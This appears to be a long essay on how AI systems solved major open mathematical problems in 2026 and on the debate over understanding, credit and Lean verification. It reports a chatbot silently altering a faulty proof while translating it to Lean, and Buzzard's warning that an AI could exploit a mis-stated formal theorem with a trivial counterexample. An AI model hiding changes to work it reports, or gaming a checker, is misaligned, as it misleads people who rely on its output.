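The people who mocked AI's multiplication were right about the failures, but many also took them as evidence of a permanent limit. That conclusion had some scientific support. In January 2025 Quanta Magazine reported that such results suggested "a hard limit" to what language models can do. It described a proof by Binghui Peng and colleagues that transformers, the usual design for these models, cannot solve certain tasks that involve combining many pieces of information.

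AI models soon got better at multiplication. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's newer o1, which reasons at length before answering, began to struggle only beyond nine digits.

Small models can also learn multiplication with the right training. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models that, after standard training, got under 1% of four-digit multiplications right, even with added layers. When the researchers also trained the smallest of these models to keep track of the running sums, it got 99% right. The original failure evidently came from the training, since the model's basic design and size had not changed.

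Peng's theorem still holds. It shows that for any given model, some tasks are too large, which doesn't imply that AI can't do research mathematics. The same is surely true of people, most of whom can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Peng said that larger models could solve much harder problems. Another proof that Quanta described showed that transformers can in principle solve a wider class of problems if they write out intermediate steps, which is roughly what the later reasoning models do.

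Multiplication, however, is a different ability from the one AI used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, not an early stage of it. A calculator would have let GPT-4 multiply long numbers correctly in 2023 without making it any better at finding proofs. Conversely, models could already handle sophisticated reasoning when the Chicago researchers were still studying failures at four-digit multiplication. Litt made a similar point about people. Many great mathematicians of the 18th and 19th centuries were also great at calculation, but a schoolchild with a calculator can now do much of that work, and nobody thinks less of modern mathematicians for using one.

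The conditions were also very different. Dziri and colleagues tested publicly available models, mostly without tools. The 2026 results came from much newer models, often with long computing times, proof-checking software, or an expert guiding the work. Some of the improvement from 2023 to 2026 therefore came from this added support. That matters when judging what a language model can do on its own, but less when counting how many open problems get solved.

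Still, multiplication and proof both require many correct steps in a row. A model with only a one-in-a-million chance of error per line would have about 3 chances in 100 million of writing all 17.4 million lines of Alpöge's proof correctly on the first attempt. No plausible improvement in accuracy would make it sensible to rely on a single attempt. Such a proof is possible because the model can try again whenever Lean rejects a step. The 2023 paper was right that uncorrected errors ruin long calculations, and much of the later progress came from finding ways to correct them.

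I would therefore leave multiplication out of the comparison and start with the Olympiad. The story would be shorter but no less dramatic, since only 16 months separate the gold medals from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The change doesn't affect djbinder's count, which compares solved problems only with other solved problems and doesn't use the multiplication results.

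## The case that solving open problems is only part of mathematics

Some of the strongest objections to the way AI is changing mathematics come from people who accept that it can solve famous problems. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration. Tao, one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories agreed that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

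The medallists concede most of djbinder's thesis, which is only about finding solutions. They object that AI companies damage mathematics by treating problems as a benchmark. Their argument also counts against a broader conclusion many people draw from the same results, that AI has overtaken mathematicians altogether.

### Theorems as evidence of understanding

The argument predates the surge. In April 2026 David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, wrote in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians had always used theorems as a stand-in for something harder to measure. He quoted the Fields medallist Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

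His main example is his own career. He raised his standing by proving a well-known conjecture about groups of symmetries, but he thinks a paper he never submitted to a journal was better work because it contained the definition that made the proof possible. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

Rewarding theorems nevertheless worked well for a long time. People usually have to invent better concepts before they can prove a hard theorem, so a proof was good evidence of a new idea. An AI may find the proof some other way, in which case the proof is much weaker evidence of a new idea. Bessis sees the same problem in teaching, where correct homework no longer shows that a student has learned anything.

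*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of Niels Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. Galois soon explained such facts through the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his framework transformed algebra. In a count of resolved problems, only Abel would get credit for this question.

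Bessis knew that this argument could sound like an excuse from people who were about to lose. It predates AI's success with open problems, though, since Thurston, who died in 2012, had already made it. But most mathematicians kept rewarding people for proving theorems, so it is understandable that outsiders thought theorems were the point of mathematics.

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and deny that AI had really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a proof in the logical sense, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which people can grasp and use. They count a problem as solved only when it has a proof that is both. In their view, OpenAI had supplied an answer and a valuable certificate that it was correct, but it was not yet clear that anyone could learn much from it.

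That standard is reasonable, but stricter than the usual one. Mathematicians generally consider the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps so that neighbouring regions differ, to have been proved in the 1970s, although the proof relied on a computer checking a huge number of cases. Anyone who applies the stricter standard to djbinder's 32 recent resolutions should also apply it to the earlier ones, which might mean removing the Kepler conjecture.

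### The Riemann proof as a test

In what Bessis called the "nuclear scenario", an AI company would, within a year, spend a few billion dollars of computing on the Riemann hypothesis and produce a Lean proof two million lines long. Mathematicians would object that nobody could understand it, and the public would not care. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, and the real proof, which arrived seven months later, was almost nine times as long as the one he had imagined.

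The number theorist Kevin Buzzard responded much as Bessis had imagined: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) quotes this in *After the heroes* and lists what others did with the proof over the next ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 300,000 lines, roughly a 58th of its original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to produce a 73-page account, which lists the steps it still takes on trust.

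This counts against part of Bessis's argument. In April he wrote that AI had almost no ability to do what the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonization, which means turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable mathematics that fits with the rest. His example was a 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, which the company Math Inc had produced with AI. Specialists saw no way to build on it. But the company Axiom extended the method of the Riemann proof to whole families of related functions within ten days, though its result takes three published theorems as given. If others can extend a proof's method, the proof has added more to mathematics than the truth of one statement.

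Canonization goes further than shortening and explaining a proof, and can involve changing the definitions and even the theorem. One would also expect the Riemann hypothesis to get more help than any other problem. Tao has called AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the interesting ones. Having a proof is therefore still different from understanding it, but the autumn's events weaken the assumption that people will have to do all the work of getting from one to the other.

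### Recombining ideas and building theories

On 28 August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", a claim that events could test more directly. They divided AI's best results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The unit distance result was both, because it used algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture. Schneier and Rafi thought an expert in that field would probably have found the disproof if they had looked, but had no reason to look.

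OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution eleven days after Schneier and Rafi's essay appeared, and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof twelve weeks after it. Schneier and Rafi had cited Claude's unsuccessful attempt at the Riemann hypothesis as one of the results that showed both AI's abilities and its limits. By the end of autumn, "nowhere near" was no longer true of solving problems.

Their other claim, that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, has held up better. McBurnett reports that Alpöge himself blames the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis on missing concepts and thinks that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". He would presumably think otherwise if a proof had supplied those concepts.

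The evidence on the other side comes from people who have worked with the models. Amit Sahai, a prominent cryptographer, wrote in September in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) that the models were "already producing beautiful new ideas" and doing far more than quickly reproducing arguments an expert would recognize. His opinion deserves weight, but an idea can be new and beautiful without amounting to a theory.

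Bessis calls the undiscovered connections in the existing literature "the Overhang" and expects it to be gigantic. A professional mathematician reads a few hundred of the millions of papers in a career, while a language model can train on all of them. The definition he is proudest of turned out to be essentially the same as a construction from a distant branch of mathematics, and he thinks a good model might have detected the resemblance before he had finished.

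Roman Sauer described a similar experience in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release. For years he had used a trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He found the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Bessis could call this harvesting the Overhang. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Both descriptions could be right, because much human creativity also consists of applying a trick in an unexpected place.

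We can't conclude much from the absence of an acclaimed AI theory by December, because theories take time to prove useful. Galois died in 1832, and no journal printed his main work on equations until 1846. If one of the 722 papers in the October release contained a definition as good as his, people might well not have noticed it yet. Schneier and Rafi expected AI to become capable of this kind of creativity too, and guessed that it would happen "sooner rather than later".

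### How mathematics could stall

Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that by solving problems quickly, AI was using up good open problems, the ones that people can learn from, "in a non-renewable fashion". He thought that identifying a promising problem had become the scarce resource, now that solving one often took little effort.

In a simple model, whether a field runs out of good problems depends on how many new ones each solution suggests. Suppose the field starts with 100 good problems and each solution suggests r new ones on average. Solving the first 100 produces 100r more, solving those produces 100r², and so on. If r is 1 or more, the problems never run out. If r is less than 1, they run out after 100 / (1 − r) have been solved, which is 1,000 problems when r = 0.9 and 200 when r = 0.5. A faster solver reaches the end sooner but doesn't change the total.

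People can also think of good problems without solving others. If they add p problems a year and solvers solve each one as soon as it appears, the long-run pace is p / (1 − r) solutions a year. With p = 5 and r = 0.5, that is ten a year no matter how powerful the AI is, which illustrates Tao's point about scarcity.

The important question is then whether r is lower when an AI solves the problem. Two days later Tao gave a reason to think it is. People who work on a problem tend to wander and play, and they pick up insights and new questions along the way. An AI that heads straight for the solution captures the flag, as he put it, but misses those lessons and the "new targets located". Earlier that week Tao had proposed that AI companies compete to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of a new solution.

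Nobody has measured r for people or for AI, so this remains a plausible conjecture. The extension of the Riemann proof is one small sign that AI solutions can open up further questions. Most fields also don't seem close to running short of open problems. In his 9 October lecture *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) said that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after massive spending on computing. The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved, but he also said that there are infinitely many problems and no limit to how hard they can be.

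In August, at a meeting at OpenAI on the future of mathematics, Litt described a different route to stagnation. Sébastien Bubeck had asked him to describe a future that everyone would like to avoid. As the organizers had asked, Litt assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, and he told a story in which progress stalls anyway. He said it was not a prediction.

The story starts with events that were already happening. Three groups had proved Feige's 1/e conjecture, a statement about probability, at almost the same time and in very similar ways, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. OpenAI's internal model had reproduced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic had reproduced many of OpenAI's results. People were using a lot of effort and computing power to find answers that somebody else already had.

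In Litt's scenario for 2027, universities still reward researchers for papers, so the best career strategy is to play "the slot machine for conjectures". A researcher asks a model to choose some conjectures, resolve them and check the work, and can produce several short papers a day without reading them. Talking about unfinished work becomes risky, because a model can complete the paper from a few key ideas. Several colleagues had already told Litt that they would no longer discuss work in progress. Tao also wrote in September that even a rumour about a problem could set off a huge AI effort to solve it first.

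By 2029 in the story, the models also build theories and make conjectures. Litt's argument therefore relies on people no longer engaging with the work, not on AI being bad at anything, so no new result can refute it the way the autumn's results refuted part of Schneier and Rafi's. Whether this counts as a stall depends on what mathematics is for. True statements would keep accumulating, and perhaps theories too, but fewer people would know them.

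The October release fits this account quite well. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, expected that checking and digesting all the proofs would take months. Tao had predicted such "proof indigestion" in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the written version of a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He expected proofs to pile up faster than people could check them, and checked proofs to pile up faster than anyone could write them up readably.

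However, the stall depends on mathematicians keeping the present incentives, which they can change. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) suggests giving a "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that a new proof used to earn. Grant Sanderson makes popular math videos, so he has an obvious interest in the idea, but it addresses the problem that Litt describes. Explanations of the Riemann proof appeared within days, before any such reform, but it's much less clear who will explain problem 207.

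### Who decides which mathematics matters

By December the remaining arguments for this view had become more philosophical. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), published on 4 December, assumes that proofs are easy to produce. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people must still decide which questions are worth asking, because "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". AI can help them explore the options, but he regards people as the reference point for what matters, not as competitors AI might beat.

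He accepts the charge that mathematicians are moving the goalposts, and considers it their job to do so. If someone invented alchemy, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold the same day. Mathematicians who once prized difficult proofs can likewise value them less when a machine produces them on demand.

Braverman's defence sounds like Bessis's but differs from it. Bessis holds that the real goal was always understanding and that mathematicians were never honest enough about it, while Braverman allows the goal to change. Braverman's position fits better with how mathematicians behaved, since they gave prizes and jobs to people who proved hard theorems. But it is less reassuring to people outside the profession, who may wonder why they should pay for goals that mathematicians can revise whenever a machine reaches the old ones.

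Braverman's answer is partly that the cost is small, since only about 8,000 people work in academic mathematical research in the United States. He also thinks that a society that hands most of its thinking to machines will need many people who can understand and question the results. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026), a mathematician at MIT, makes the related argument that understanding is useful because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know, and so can't just order answers from a machine. This is a good argument for somebody having the understanding, but a weaker one for that somebody always being human, because a capable AI could also tell people that they had asked the wrong question.

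Braverman's main claim is about authority rather than ability, so no theorem could overturn it. It could be true even if AI were better than people at every mathematical task, including proposing good questions. Even djbinder's count depends on such human choices, because the mention ranking reflects which problems people thought were worth writing about.

### The comparison with Go

djbinder also thinks that a great deal is at stake for mathematicians, and chooses AlphaGo as the nearest parallel. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls the 37th move of the second game, which surprised nearly all the commentators. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and said afterwards that AlphaGo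 was surely creative.

Bessis had rejected this comparison in April, when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, said that mathematics, like Go and chess, is a closed system with rules. Bessis replied that Go has a winner and a loser, so if AI "wins" at mathematics, human thought must have lost. For a similar reason, De Toffoli and Duede object to the advice that mathematicians should just keep playing, as Go players have done. They think mathematics was never a game, so they see this advice as an unnecessary retreat.

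djbinder rejects the comparison for almost the opposite reason, which is that mathematicians are worse off than Go players, because a theorem stays proved. A young mathematician who had hoped to be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis has lost something that no Go player lost in 2016.

This argument is convincing for people who want to be first. It also strengthens Tao's concern about supply, since problems can run out only if solutions are permanent. But djbinder says in the same passage that the aim of mathematics is "to further our understanding of formal structures", and Bessis and the Fields medallists say almost the same. Understanding is less permanent than a theorem, because each generation has to learn the ideas again, while a Lean certificate remains valid even if everyone forgets the proof. If understanding is the aim, much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis began on 20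 November.

The argument supports djbinder's view of what mathematicians have lost and the critics' view of what is left to do. It doesn't establish that people will do it. The explanations AI wrote in November are evidence against that assumption, though people directed the work and were the intended readers.

The claim that the event "has no precedent in the history of science" is harder to accept as stated. Schneier and Rafi mention protein folding, where machine learning solved a long-standing scientific problem and led to a Nobel Prize. But that was one problem in one field. The 2026 results reached many parts of mathematics within months, and it is hard to think of another science where that has happened.

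### How mathematicians reacted

djbinder writes that reactions varied but that most mathematicians were "shocked and disoriented", and links to the Proofs and Prompts collection. Its editors asked for gut feelings within two days of the October release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu, on the last day of a week-long national holiday in China, opened the list and found almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this to happen about a year later.

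Nicholas Williams felt an era was ending and was sad for people who enjoy solving problems, but he insisted that the goal must be human understanding. Henry Bradford was disoriented and worried most about whether bright young people would still have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Wilton was angry. He called the release a tsunami and said that a company trying to ruin mathematics as a community could hardly do better.

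Shock and the argument about understanding often appeared together in these responses, sometimes in the same paragraph, but the responses came from people who chose to write in, so they can't show what most mathematicians felt. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) had found the tone of the community's blogs "generally positive and encouraging", but it appeared on 5 October, the day before the release. A month later, in *Slow Maths*, Isabelle Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compared AI to doping and put much of the blame on a profession that had already come to value publications and prizes over substance.

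### Where the two sides differ on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no amount of counting will settle it. Other parts depend on facts that people could check.

One question is whether AI has produced concepts that mathematicians go on to use. Schneier and Rafi said in August that it had not produced a substantial new framework, while Sahai saw beautiful new ideas a month later. A fair test would be to count how many later papers adopt a definition that first appeared in an AI's proof, although this would take years.

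It also matters how quickly people come to understand the proofs, and how much of the explaining AI can do. The Riemann proof went from 17.4 million lines to a 45-page outline in ten days. Litt's story will look too gloomy if the less famous results in the October release get similar treatment, and about right if most of them still have no readable account in a year or two. Tao's concern about supply depends on whether AI solutions lead to as many good new problems as human ones do.

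The two sides also differ on how much people contribute to the solutions themselves. On 31 October, in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quoted a report from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that lists "providing key ideas" among the tasks for which human expertise will remain essential. But three weeks earlier, he had told an audience that, increasingly often, the person prompting the AI needed no special expertise.

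## How much of the work was the AI's own, and how it was checked

djbinder's thesis covers two rather different kinds of solution. An autonomous result is a solution that an AI found without mathematical guidance from a person. An AI-assisted result is one that a person found or steered with substantial help from an AI. Both kinds appeared in 2026, and some results are hard to place because few people have seen the prompts.

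Even an autonomous result involves people, who choose the problem, pay for the computing and decide whether to believe the answer. Epoch AI judged that AI had already made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July, and gave the unit distance problem as an example. So the later results matter more for showing how often AI does this, and on how hard a problem, than for showing that it can.

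### July and August

Some of July's results concerned two well-known conjectures. One, the cycle double cover conjecture, is about networks of points joined by links. It says that if cutting any single link still leaves a route between its two ends, then one can choose a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. The corners and edges of a cube form such a network, and the outlines of its six faces are suitable loops, because every edge borders two faces. The same method works for any network of this kind that can be drawn on paper without links crossing, so the difficulty lies in the others.

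The Jacobian conjecture better shows how checking a result can be separate from assigning credit for it. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

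A counterexample is a set of polynomials with a constant, non-zero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output. Anyone with standard algebra software can check one by computing the determinant and substituting the two inputs. This check is the same whether Alpöge or Claude thought of the formula. Pagel lists Alpöge's disproof among the problems solved with AI, so it belongs with the AI-assisted results unless more evidence shows that Alpöge only supplied the question.

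Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress towards the main result for at least ten years. According to the company's account, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an unreleased version of its Astra model found the arguments. People used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized the proofs by writing them in Lean.

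By this account, the AI found the solutions autonomously but did not write them up autonomously. OpenAI said that finding the solutions would take roughly $2,000 of computing at its public prices. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026) understood it as the cost of each. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

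### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The forced Navier–Stokes result of September cost much more. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the problem, and Grossman puts the cost at $15 million of computing over 88 hours. The agents found a smooth flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force, and OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, includes the result in a list of formalized theorems in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

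The Lean version establishes the theorem, but it doesn't check the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without pointing out the change, and produced a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the original argument was sound.

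The Lean proof for Navier–Stokes also differs from the written one, though in this case nobody has shown that the written argument is wrong. At one point the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) by adding up a series over frequencies in two dimensions. The series converges if its terms shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. Four extra derivatives of the input make the terms shrink like the inverse fourth power, and a division then reduces this to the inverse third, which is enough. The Lean proof uses five extra derivatives to keep the inverse fourth power after the division. It also proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different method.

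The extra derivative is probably harmless, because the functions involved are smooth and can be differentiated as many times as needed. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so an expert may still be able to compare one paper with one Lean file, and someone has to do this before the certificate counts as evidence for the paper's argument.

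The dispute over credit is about where the method came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge. He says OpenAI took up their approach after hearing about their unpublished work. According to Grossman, the two also believe OpenAI may have used the records of their sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies having seen their work and says Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) both cover the dispute.

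Both sides have a stake in the answer, because Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor and OpenAI wants credit for a famous result. An outsider would need the training records and the agents' logs to settle this. A rumour may also have helped without conveying any method, by persuading someone at OpenAI that the problem was worth spending $15 million on. The theorem is true whoever is right, but the solution was AI-assisted if Buckmaster's account is correct, with help from two people who had not agreed to give it. If OpenAI is right, it may well be the most expensive autonomous result so far.

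On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof that the breakdown can happen without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also announced a proof for the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Tao considered both proofs readable but the Navier–Stokes one incomplete. Tao also reported that both were heavily AI-assisted and had computer-checkable versions. No one disputes that the mathematicians contributed to the proofs.

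### The October release

OpenAI's August release lacked a count of failures, but the October release included one. Leech and colleagues collected most of these figures, many of which come from OpenAI itself:

| Measure | October release |
|---|---:|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Papers | 722 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
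| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Average computing per result | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Results with a published prompt | 10 |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Other proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" their problems. The results that make progress without resolving the problem are presumably the remaining 10%.

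The model published something on about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%, though a rate depends heavily on which problems one includes. The human success rate on the same list was zero, because no one who had tried these problems had solved them.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of each solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each full solution needed about 51 hours of computing and cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take. The estimate leaves out the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which used a different procedure.

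*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, they are the largest collection of autonomous results anyone has published. However, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten results. For the other 362, readers have to rely on the company's account. A single prompt could also contain a lot of mathematical advice.

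The scale of the project makes the company's account believable. Having an expert spend just one day on each of the 4,000 problems would have taken about 16 working years and required experts in most branches of mathematics. OpenAI could have guided the model on a few chosen problems, but it is unlikely to have done so on all of them.

### Papers that experts could not read

Many mathematicians found the papers unreadable. The Mastodon mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Grossman heard similar reports about other papers.

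The style matters because most of the results have no complete Lean proof, so the main way to check them is for an expert to read the argument. If experts can't follow it, nobody really knows whether it is right. The three withdrawn papers, which contained a sign error, had no Lean code. Leech and colleagues call repairs like the other 14 normal for mathematics at this level. That is fair, but human authors usually make such repairs before release, and these were made after hundreds of papers had come out on the same day.

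Part of the problem was avoidable. Another post from theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a writer who says that "Lance", presumably the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games paper and got one. The writer wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases, and funding for workshops on understanding the major results. Clearer text would help people find errors, but an AI rewriting a paper can also fix a faulty argument without noting the change, as the chatbot did with the cubic.

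### When the formal statement drifts

A result with Lean code may seem safe from all this. On 12 November the number theorist Kevin Buzzard explained why it might not be in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about any such code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
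3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard had no reason to think the October results would fail these tests, but nobody had yet finished checking many of them.

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement means the same as the original one. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He writes this in two lines of Lean that look right, but they use the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false.

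If someone is trying to prove the theorem, this slip only wastes time, because a false statement has no proof for Lean to accept. It is dangerous when someone is trying to disprove the theorem, because an AI could submit the three zeros as a counterexample and Lean would correctly confirm that they refute the statement as typed. People would notice the mistake with Fermat's theorem, but a similar one in an obscure conjecture could lead to a false announcement of a disproof.

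The opposite mistake, making the statement too easy, can undermine a claimed proof, as in the earlier example of n² + n + 41 with n limited to values below 40.

Some of the October files prove less than their papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. This wasn't deception, because OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper. But anyone who counts every paper with Lean code as verified would be wrong about roughly one in eight.

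Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics that experts have checked. The company Axiom has formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's proof worked.

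### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "x is true or y is false or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. People had found faster methods, but these still took exponential time. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

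On 26 October, OpenAI published a method whose running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0. This doesn't settle P versus NP, because the time could still grow faster than any fixed power of n. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof, which a computer can check. Within days, other researchers posted simpler proofs that people could read, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

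Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This is strong evidence of an autonomous result on a famous problem, though it also comes from the company that built the model. Given that date, Claude can't have got the idea from the paper OpenAI published ten days later.

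### The Riemann hypothesis and other November results

Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis was quite different. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Pagel describes repeated attempts in which AI agents worked in parallel to prove smaller claims, while others supervised them and abandoned dead ends.

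That makes the proof AI-assisted. Choosing the setting and the ideas to combine is a large part of research, and few people could have done it. But the AI did an enormous amount of the work. Alpöge estimated that a version for human readers would be more than 250,000 pages long, so he can't have checked the details himself.

People had good reason to be suspicious. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes, somebody announces a proof of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered Buzzard's four questions a day after Alpöge's announcement:

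- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's.
- Several checking programs by different authors accepted the proof. Two of them come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false one, so even a flaw in Lean's own logic would be unlikely to matter.

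The statement is short enough for a patient reader to follow. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. *The Twenty Lines*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, removes these exceptions one at a time. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the function is zero at −2.

The first version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean didn't exclude 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction gives it one of about −0.977. It took two experts, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, to notice that if this artificial value had happened to be 0, the Lean version of one of the most famous statements in mathematics would have been trivially false. The value isn't 0, so the exception for 1 turns out to make no difference.

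Two mathematicians also published detailed records of their own checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compiled all 175,187 parts of the proof without errors and found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) got the same result on his university's computers. Both used Claude Code, another Anthropic product, to run the checks, but the verdict comes from ordinary checking programs, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

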